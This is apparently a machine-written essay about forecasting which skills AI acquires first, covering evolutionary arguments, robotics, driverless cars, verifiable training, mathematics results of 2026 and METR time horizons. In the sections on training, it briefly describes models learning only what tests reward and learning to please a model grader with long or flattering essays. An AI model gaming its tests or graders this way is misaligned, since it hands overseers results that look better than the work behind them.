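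Erdil also explains why this order surprises people. Strong selection over a long time leaves little difference between individuals. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so walking looks easy and mathematics looks hard.

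This suggests a way to forecast the order without knowing anything about evolutionary history. Among people who have practised a task for the same length of time, the bigger the gap between the median performer and the best, the sooner AI should automate the task. Suppose a hundred people spend a month learning chess and another hundred spend a month learning to carry a tray of full glasses through a crowded room. The best chess player will beat the median one nearly every time, but the best waiter will spill only a little less than the median waiter, so by Erdil's rule AI will learn chess first.

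Erdil offers the gap as one signal among several, but it has a serious weakness, because its size depends on which version of a skill someone chooses to measure. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, so the gap there is tiny, but violinists differ greatly even after the same hours of practice. With these measures, the rule would predict that robots learn the violin before they learn to clear a table.

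The claim about selection is also uncertain. If evolution found the best possible design for a hand or an eye quite early, the hundreds of millions of years that followed made no difference. Erdil concedes this, but replies that AI's poor performance at some tasks suggests that long selection did help. The theory is supposed to explain that poor performance, though, so the performance cannot count for much as independent evidence.

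From all this Erdil derives an order. The tasks that AI should automate earlier, in part or in full, are these:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital pictures
- large parts of senior management, especially what managers can do remotely

The jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because they require dexterity. Working in person does not by itself protect a job. Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists, for example, do not need complex physical skills. Erdil expects AI to make managers much more productive without replacing them, because there are social and legal reasons to keep people in those posts and little data from which AI could learn the work.

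### Robots in 2026

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built humanoid robots at MIT and has founded several robot companies, has kept an unusually careful record of forecasts about physical skills. He published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked them every year since. The table combines two of his reviews, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026.

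| Milestone | Earliest date, as predicted in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and, he hoped, by 2040) | Very slow progress on hands with fingers |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one kind |
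| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo has something that looks like this, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Will not happen before 2028 |

Predictions of this form are fairly safe, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct even if the robot never arrives. But they would have failed if physical skills had improved as quickly as language did. Only the first taxi prediction came close to failing. In 2018 many readers probably thought Brooks was a pessimist, but he now thinks he was a little too optimistic overall.

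Robots have progressed most slowly in using their hands. They have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, but they do it with suction cups, which bend to fit whatever they touch. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the makers of humanoid robots were mostly showing a slow pinching grip, and that none had shown a robot that could feel for an unseen object or handle several small objects at once in one hand. Humanoid robots also could not open a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle and close it again safely, as a four-year-old can. Laundry is especially hard because cloth changes shape when touched. Brooks listed clothing among the things for which a special-purpose gripper could still open an enormous market, so he evidently considered the problem unsolved.

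He argues that progress is slow because developers collect the wrong data and train robots in ways that ignore the forces and inertia a hand has to control. He also thinks that helping an elderly person out of bed will require new materials and mechanical designs, which training cannot supply. These explanations have little to do with evolution. If he is right about the hardware, part of the delay comes from the robot's body, which a theory about brains cannot explain.

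One of Brooks's own observations suggests that the robot's program is an obstacle as well as its body. He says that whenever companies demonstrated handling skills in front of an audience, a person was operating the robot remotely. If a person can do a job with the robot's hands and the program cannot, the hands are good enough for that job.

The program probably doesn't lack computing speed. Erdil thinks a single H100, a chip made for AI, has about as much raw processing power as the human brain. The chip is at least roughly as fast as the computer Moravec thought a humanlike robot would need.

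### Driverless cars in 2026

Driving requires a lot of perception but very little dexterity. Brooks counts three controls in a car, for steering, power and braking, compared with around 80 joints in a humanoid robot. Cars are therefore a good test of whether perception is hard for AI even when the movements are simple.

Self-driving cars have had much better results than robot hands. Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, but nearly half of the miles they drove there were without a passenger, according to an analysis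 of data from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The cars also crash less than people do. By Waymo's count, they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted, so these figures cover a limited kind of driving.

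People still help Waymo's cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, for example, and Waymo pays gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks writes that Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after a number of safety incidents.

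Whether Brooks's prediction of 2032 has failed therefore depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo reached the milestone in San Francisco about eight years early if it is enough to have no driver in the car, but no company has reached it if the car must also manage without any remote human help. Brooks accepts remote help for the 50-city milestone. He expected Waymo to be in ten major cities by the end of 2026 and saw no way for it to grow fivefold in the following year. Waymo passed ten sooner than he expected, but to reach 50 it would still have to more than triple the 14 cities it had in September.

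Driverless taxis don't fit the evolutionary view well. At the start of 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in five cities, while the best AI agents, according to figures from Bengio and colleagues, could not yet reliably do a morning's programming. AI was therefore driving taxis commercially, which relies on some of the oldest human skills, before it could reliably do a programmer's job, which relies on much newer ones. A defender of the view can reply that driverless cars needed many years of road tests, whereas agents that write software improved from almost nothing in a few years.

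### How Erdil's order has held up

Two years after Erdil's forecast, the top of the list looks right. By late 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems in mathematics and completing long software tasks. The bottom also looks right, since robots cannot deal with unfamiliar door handles, let alone replace a gearbox or a kidney.

The middle of Erdil's prediction is harder to judge, because Erdil predicts that AI will automate art and management "partially or fully" but gives no level of performance for either. A program that writes one passable advertising jingle could count as partial automation of music, and by that standard the prediction could hardly fail. A stricter milestone, such as an AI-written novel that readers choose over novels by established writers, might put art well after software.

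The correct predictions are also weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation than they seem. In December 2024 language models could already write code and solve mathematics problems, while robots could do very little in a home. Anyone who expected existing strengths to grow would have made much the same predictions without considering natural selection.

Ranking tasks by how much training data is available would produce a similar list. People have published vast amounts of text and code, but hardly anyone has recorded what their fingers feel while they tighten a pipe. Since the skills that are new in evolution are mostly the ones people write down, we cannot tell from most tasks whether a skill's evolutionary age or its training data matters more. Erdil includes both factors, and expects AI to automate a task sooner if developers can train it on much more data than a person sees in a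 lifetime.

Evolutionary age and the amount of available data do lead to different predictions for recognising objects in pictures. Sight is hundreds of millions of years old and vital to survival, so on age alone this skill should have come near the end. But the abundance of photographs to learn from outweighed that long history, and computers became good at recognising objects in the early 2010s, roughly a decade before they could hold a conversation.

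## The view that capabilities follow data, checkable answers and investment

Some researchers think that the order in which AI acquires capabilities has mostly practical causes, such as the supply of photographs that helped computers recognise objects. On this view, AI acquires a skill sooner if people have produced many examples of it, if a computer can grade attempts at it, and if companies spend money on it. A forecaster who accepts this needs to know how developers train AI, but can ignore how old a skill is or how much intelligence it seems to take.

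### What a model learns from text

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the first stage of training, in which a language model repeatedly receives a passage with its last word missing and has to supply the word. This can take knowledge of cooking if the passage is a recipe, or of what the earlier lines do if it is a computer program. A model that trains on enough of both gets better at both. Developers therefore don't have to plan or pay for each skill separately when people have already written about it at great length.

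Wei has described AI as superhuman at contest mathematics but poor at translating rare languages. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's commentary on one of Wei's talks, attributes the contrast to how easily each task can be checked, and gives the example of Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. That explanation seems wrong for Tlingit. A French translation is no easier for a computer to check, yet models translate French very well, because their training text contains a huge amount of French and hardly any Tlingit.

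Conversation also came early, even though no program can reliably grade it. People have published an enormous number of questions, answers and arguments for models to learn from.

Models can learn less from text about how to do difficult work, because people mostly publish the finished product. A proof in a journal leaves out the ideas that failed, and a public program rarely comes with a record of how someone found its bugs. A model that only imitates such text learns what good work looks like but gets little practice in producing it.

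### One training loop for code

Reinforcement learning supplies the practice. Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the days between two dates. The developers have prepared tests, one of which requires the answer 366 for 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024. A simple version of the loop goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight programs. It chooses each word partly at random, so the programs differ.
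2. A computer runs all eight on the tests, in a sealed-off environment where a bad program can do no damage.
3. A program that passes every test scores 1, and any other scores 0. Say that two pass.
4. The training procedure subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score. The two good programs now have +0.75 each and the six bad ones −0.25.
5. The procedure adjusts the model's connections so that the choices in the good programs become more likely and those in the bad programs less likely.
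6. The model moves on to another task.

Nobody has to read the programs, so developers can run this loop a huge number of times. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called training against automatic rewards the major new stage of 2025. He wrote that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles had learned on their own to break problems into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025).

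The loop works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight programs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about an 8% chance of producing at least one good program in a group of eight, but if it succeeds once in a million, the chance is less than one in 100,000. A model usually has to learn enough from text to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve the skill, which is one reason an automatic check is not enough by itself.

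The model also learns only what the tests reward. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass any test with dates between 1901 and 2099, but it will wrongly count 1900 as one. Keles points out that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system. Tests therefore leave out some of what people want from a program.

### Which tasks a computer can mark

Wei's "verifier's law", published in 2025, goes further than saying that easily checked tasks are easier to train on. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions that make training easier:

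- people agree on what a good answer is
- checking an answer takes seconds
- a computer can check many answers at once
- the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer
- the check can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them

A website such as Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Someone can invent a diet in a moment but then need years to find out whether it is good for people.

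Karpathy made a similar claim in 2025, but his three conditions are more about whether an AI can practise a task than whether its answer can be checked. In the extract Hsu (2025) quotes, the AI must be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. These conditions help explain why robots lag behind. It is easy to check whether a kitchen is clean, but a robot that has cleaned one cannot practise again until somebody makes it dirty, and every broken glass costs money. Wei likewise thinks that progress has been faster on computers than in the physical world because each attempt takes less time. Neither explanation depends on how long ago a skill evolved.

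Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But researchers rarely build a benchmark from tasks they cannot score, and Wei accepts that such a benchmark would struggle to become popular. We therefore have a long record of AI's progress on checkable tasks, but very little data on hard-to-check tasks to compare it with.

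Tasks can also become easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a contest problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests does the same for many programming problems. Someone who ranked tasks by how easily computers can mark them today would underrate any task for which someone writes good tests next year.

### Retries and tolerance for error

An automatic check remains useful after training. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers can use more computing power on a question by having the model attempt it several times and choose the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success and twenty give 99%. A reliable check lets the user pick out a right answer from the twenty, most of which will be wrong. Real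 attempts are not fully independent, as METR found when an agent failed some tasks every time, so retries help less in practice.

People can also start using an unreliable system early if its output is quick to check. A clerk, for example, can read every draft before sending it. A doctor who receives a warning about a patient can't check it as quickly, and a false or missed warning can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, citing a sepsis prediction tool that did much worse in hospitals than its developer's tests had suggested. AI may therefore learn two tasks equally well in the same year, but people may start using it for them years apart.

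### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of this view because a computer can check a formal proof completely. Mathematicians usually write such proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The 722 papers solved or advanced 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that most came from a single prompt with an instruction to solve the problem even if it was "open", meaning not yet solved by anyone. One result concerns multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, which computers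 do constantly. The number of steps in the best known method grew roughly as n to the power 2.37, and the model lowered the power to 2.25.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too much for any person to digest (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge had played a central part in telling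 Claude which ideas to explore, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

These results seem to support verifier's law strongly, but AI's success with informal proofs complicates that explanation. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe AI as remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally, and well over half of OpenAI's October papers had no formal proof of their main result. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. In one of these papers, the model proved an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was only a corollary from the same paper.

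Formal checking also often came after the discovery. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. For Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, the interval between discovery and formal checking was more than five weeks, by OpenAI's account in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI's model Astra had earlier solved ten open problems and written the Lean versions afterwards, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

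| Result | Proof in ordinary language | Formal proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (Astra) | First | Afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes | After about 88 hours | 17 hours later |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 9 September 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| The 722 October papers | All | Some Lean code for about 45% |
| Riemann hypothesis | None at the announcement | Released at the announcement |

Lean therefore cannot have guided the search for most of these proofs by accepting or rejecting finished attempts, but it could still have mattered in training. A model might learn to reason on problems with known answers, which a computer can mark instantly, and then apply the same habits to unsolved problems. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes a problem that a computer can check directly from one that merely resembles a set of problems with answer keys. Research mathematics without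 Lean is the second kind. This explanation is plausible, but in its announcement OpenAI described how much computing the model used on each result, not how it trained the model.

The model also seems to have checked its own work. Zvi reports that it spent much of its effort on verification, and argues that this must have worked well, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. A careful reader can find the flaw in a mathematical argument by thought alone, without an experiment or a customer's opinion. Mathematics may therefore suit AI because it can be checked this way, whether or not anyone uses Lean.

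In the broader sense, checking an answer can take far longer than Wei's "few seconds". Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of a conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres and still could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Anyone who applied Wei's conditions strictly would have correctly expected AI to master contest problems before research problems, but would have expected a longer gap between the two.

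Ease of checking may help to predict that AI will master proofs before diplomacy, but it does not predict when AI will do so or which theorems it will prove first. Lean, an automatic proof checker, dates from 2013, more than a decade before AI could make much use of it. And although a computer could in principle check a proof for any of the 4,000 problems, the model made progress on only about one in eleven.

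### Open-ended work

Many valuable tasks, even in mathematics, have no answer that a computer can check. Fields medalist Terence Tao argued in October 2026 that solving problems is only a means to the broader goals of mathematics. A computer can check a proof but cannot easily judge whether the theorem was worth proving or whether an explanation would help a student.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main example is AI research. Most tests of whether AI can do such research use tasks with easily verified results, and AI has improved quickly on these tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues' project had leading agents do open-ended research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The project plans to repeat the exercise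 with newer models.

This is the pattern that verifier's law predicts, but it could have other causes. Open-ended projects tend to be long, and agents fail more often on long tasks of any kind. Researchers also publish far more about their results than about how they decided what to study, so models have less to learn from when it comes to choosing research questions. It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing, because people have to judge open-ended work one piece at a time. A few rejected papers show that these agents were not yet competent researchers, but they are a poor measure of how fast agents are improving.

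### Can models do the checking?

If a model can judge work reliably, developers can use it in place of the tests in the training loop, and many more tasks become verifiable. There were signs of this in mathematics by November 2025, when a Chinese team released a model tested by having one AI write proofs and another check them. The model scored 118 out of 120 in a leading North American mathematics competition (BNT's *Нов математически ИИ впечатлява с резултати, по-високи от човешките*).

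The best evidence from 2026 comes from models that translate ordinary proofs into Lean, whose kernel can then check them. In May, Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but these versions were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts found that the translation worked. In November, Anthropic said it could do the same in 30 hours. Within about six months, a large body of mathematics had become much easier to check.

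The kernel checks the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it is meant to. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right to a casual reader but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The problem also occurs in real work. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thought the code did solve the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)).

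Outside mathematics there is usually no kernel to check a model's answers. Another model can mark essays, but a model trained on those marks will learn the marker's weaknesses along with its good judgement, and may learn that long or flattering essays score well. Developers have made more progress by building simulated environments where models can practise. A 2025 news headline in Gwern's *'RL scaling' directory* describes start-ups that build copies of Amazon and Gmail to train agents. In a copy of Gmail, a computer can check whether the agent sent an email to the right person and then restore the mailbox for another attempt, though whether the email was tactful is harder to check.

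So far, models have extended automatic checking furthest in areas where people already agreed on what counts as correct. If graders for essays, strategy or research become equally trustworthy, the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe should narrow. A forecast based on what computers could check in 2026 would then predict those skills later than they arrive.

### Investment as a rival explanation

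Coding meets nearly all of Wei's conditions, but it also attracted a great deal of investment. Businesses pay well for programming, and AI companies employ many programmers, so a better coding model speeds up their own work. If AI companies had put the same effort into bookkeeping, AI might have become good at bookkeeping first.

In notes on Karpathy's ideas, dsebastien describes ease of checking and economics together as the best current explanation of why AI is good at some tasks and bad at similar ones, though Karpathy considers it incomplete. dsebastien adds that when a company invests in reinforcement learning for a new field, AI can become strong in that field by the company's next release. If so, a forecaster may learn more from a company's hiring and spending than from its latest test scores.

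Mathematics is consistent with the investment explanation, because companies have spent heavily on it even though few customers will pay for a theorem about prime numbers. Axiom Math, a start-up that formally checks mathematics, raised $200 million in March 2026, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. A famous proof is also good publicity for an AI company, as a chess victory was for computer makers.

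Tasks with checkable answers also attract investment. Toner explains that developers like automatically marked questions because they can add computing power and watch the scores rise. A company with a new data centre will prefer a task on which it can see progress within days. If AI then becomes good at that task, the immediate cause is the investment, but the company chose the task because it was easy to check.

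An experiment could separate the effect of automatic checking from the effect of investment. Researchers would choose several pairs of tasks that a model initially does equally well and that have similar amounts of training text, then spend the same sum on each task. In each pair, a computer would mark one task and people would mark the other. If the model improved much more on the automatically marked tasks, automatic checking would matter in its own right. If it improved about equally on both, the early success of coding would owe more to how much companies spent on it.

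Skills that attract little investment would also be informative. English bell-ringers compose long sequences of changes under strict rules. A computer can check at once whether a composition follows the rules, but hardly anyone would pay an AI company to write one. If a model became excellent at this on a small training budget, that would favour checkability as the explanation. Skill at negotiating business deals, by contrast, is worth a lot of money, but the quality of a deal may not be clear for years. If AI became an excellent negotiator only after very heavy spending, that would show that enough money can make up for the lack of a quick check.

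Companies rarely publish what they spend on each skill, so outsiders can seldom make these comparisons. Forecasters therefore have no way to weigh data, checkable answers and investment against each other when they conflict. Legal advice, for example, has abundant text and wealthy customers, but a contract's faults may not come to light until a lawsuit ten years later. Forecasters would expect AI to master legal advice early if they gave the most weight to data, but late if they gave the most weight to checkable answers.

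## The view that no rule predicts the order, and tests of human against machine difficulty

If forecasters cannot weigh the known causes of progress against each other, there may be no usable rule for the order. Narayanan takes this view in a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He writes that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting what AI will be able to do, and that their only principle for telling easy tasks from hard ones is Moravec's paradox, which he thinks has no predictive power.

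Narayanan looked for the evidence behind the paradox and found that nobody had tested it, although some of the field's pioneers repeat it as fact. A test would need a sample of tasks and measures of how hard each one is for people and for AI. If the paradox is true, a graph of difficulty for AI against difficulty for people should slope downwards, because AI should do best at what people find hardest. But the slope depends on which tasks go into the sample, and Narayanan argues that researchers consider only the tasks that make the paradox look true.

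### How the choice of tasks can create the paradox

Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or telling how bright a picture is. Programmers solve thousands of these without attracting attention. Other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered ancient script. Researchers seldom discuss these either, because they make almost no progress on them.

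Tasks that are easier for people than for machines, or the reverse, get most of the attention. Football is a good test of progress in robotics because it is hard for robots, yet people play it easily, so we know that the skill is possible. Computers can easily search the web, which is hard for people, and this is so useful that companies keep paying to improve it.

Suppose there are 100 tasks: 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are hard only for people, and 25 are hard only for machines. Knowing that a task is hard for people then doesn't help predict whether it is hard for machines, so the correlation between the two is 0. (It would be +1 if the same tasks were hard for both, and −1 if every task that was hard for one was easy for the other.) Suppose also that researchers notice all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only five of the tasks that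 are easy for both and five of those that are hard for both.

| Kind of task | All tasks | Tasks that researchers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both (judging brightness) | 25 | 5 |
| Hard for both (predicting share prices) | 25 | 5 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines (football) | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines (web search) | 25 | 25 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.67 |

In both columns, half the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for machines. The correlation is then the share of tasks that are hard for both or easy for both, minus the share that are hard for only one. For the 60 noticed tasks, that is 10/60 − 50/60, or −0.67. Someone who studied only those tasks would find strong support for Moravec's paradox, even though it is false in this example.

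The same filter can make a positive correlation between human and machine difficulty look negative. In an invented example of 100 tasks, people and machines agree on 70, half of them easy and half hard. Of the other 30, half are easy for people and hard for machines, and half are the reverse. The true correlation is +0.4, but researchers who noticed all 30 disagreements and only a fifth of the agreements would measure about −0.36. Narayanan does not estimate how strong the real filter is. His argument shows that the familiar examples are poor evidence for the paradox, though the paradox might still be true.

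A defender of the paradox can reply that a rule doesn't have to cover tasks like noughts and crosses. It would be useful enough if it worked for the tasks people care about. In the example, 25 of the 30 noticed tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, so a forecaster who used the paradox to predict that all 30 would be easy for machines would be right 83% of the time.

This reply works only if people choose the tasks without knowing how machines do at them. In the example, researchers notice a task because they already know people and machines differ on it. Someone who wonders whether AI will soon be able to pick hit songs knows that people find it hard, but doesn't know whether it will turn out like web search or like share prices. The right figure for that forecaster is the one for all 100 tasks, 50%. The reply would be much better for tasks that matter for some independent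 reason, such as being part of a paid job, and a fair test of the paradox would draw from a list of such tasks.

### Reasoning, common sense and computer vision

Narayanan also disputes both halves of the paradox. Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy for machines came from programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks in a given order. Such programs do well in closed settings such as chess, where someone can write down all the rules, but they soon go wrong in the real world. Reasoning about an open-ended problem takes common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the skills that are hard for machines. If they are right, most reasoning is hard for machines too.

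Narayanan suggests two other things that could hold AI back in law and medicine. The first is a lack of quick, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and find out at once who won each, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments that way. The second is that medical reasoning cannot get far ahead of what medicine has discovered. The first is very close to Wei's point about verification, so Narayanan does not reject rules completely. He also says that five or six decades of evidence show how much depends on whether a domain is closed or open, which a forecaster could use as a rough rule. That rule fits mathematics, which is about as closed as a subject can be and where AI went on to solve hundreds of open problems later in 2026.

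Narayanan uses computer vision as a counterexample to the other half of the paradox. People used to cite it as a typical hard problem for AI, until deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units, suddenly made programs much better at recognising objects in about 2012. Researchers had most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*, but they also needed the computing power of graphics chips, which they began using for AI only around the time of the breakthrough. In 2010, the paradox would not have helped a forecaster predict that programs were about to improve at a skill researchers had struggled with for decades.

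People then stopped using vision as an example of the paradox. This is the same selection effect spread over time. If people drop each example once machines master it, the remaining examples will always seem to confirm the rule.

The breakthrough in computer vision is better evidence against confident dates than against all forecasts of order. Moravec correctly expected machines to master chess before they could see well, but no one could have used his paradox to predict that good vision would come about 15 years after Deep Blue rather than 50.

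Narayanan thinks that the paradox misleads people. Those who believe that reasoning is easy for AI expect it to run companies and governments soon, while those who believe that robotics is hard see no need to prepare for robots. He admits that a breakthrough in reasoning or robotics could come tomorrow. He advises people to adapt to technologies that we know are coming instead of trying to predict breakthroughs. There is usually time to adapt. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam with electric power.

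However, Narayanan's advice to policymakers still depends on someone judging which technologies are coming. He writes that when Waymo began its road tests, there was little reason to doubt that driverless cars would one day be viable, and that judgement is itself a forecast of a capability.

### Testing the link within software

METR's time horizon studies provide the kind of measurements Narayanan asks for, though mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. METR measures how hard a task is for people by how long it takes them. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They note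 that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, according to METR, and a program scores them. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A more capable agent has a higher α. The slope, β, measures how much harder a task becomes for the agent when it takes people twice as long. β would be 0 if human time didn't predict the agent's success, and negative if the agent did better on tasks that take people longer.

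In METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour time horizon would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. So within software, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI, which is the opposite of what a literal reading of the paradox predicts.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted the curve so that it could bend. They found that the time a task takes people was a good predictor of its difficulty for AI overall, but that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

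They also found that tasks of the same length can differ a good deal in difficulty. An agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the time humans take were all that mattered. METR's GPT-5 agent was therefore not unusual in always passing some tasks and always failing others of similar length.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

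METR's tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. These conditions probably help AI more than people, so a one-hour task in METR's set may be much easier for AI than an hour of ordinary work.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work,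 and that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

METR has since tested models on harder-to-score work itself. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The amount of judgement a piece of research work takes, as well as the number of hours, therefore helps predict whether AI can do it.

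### Comparing fields

The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI much less well when the tasks come from different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, estimates time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The table gives the results for the best models of early 2025.

| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time | Are longer tasks harder for AI? |
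|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and maths contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Yes |
| Difficult science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Yes for a weaker model, much less for the best |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Not measured |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure | Hardly |
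| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months | Not measured |

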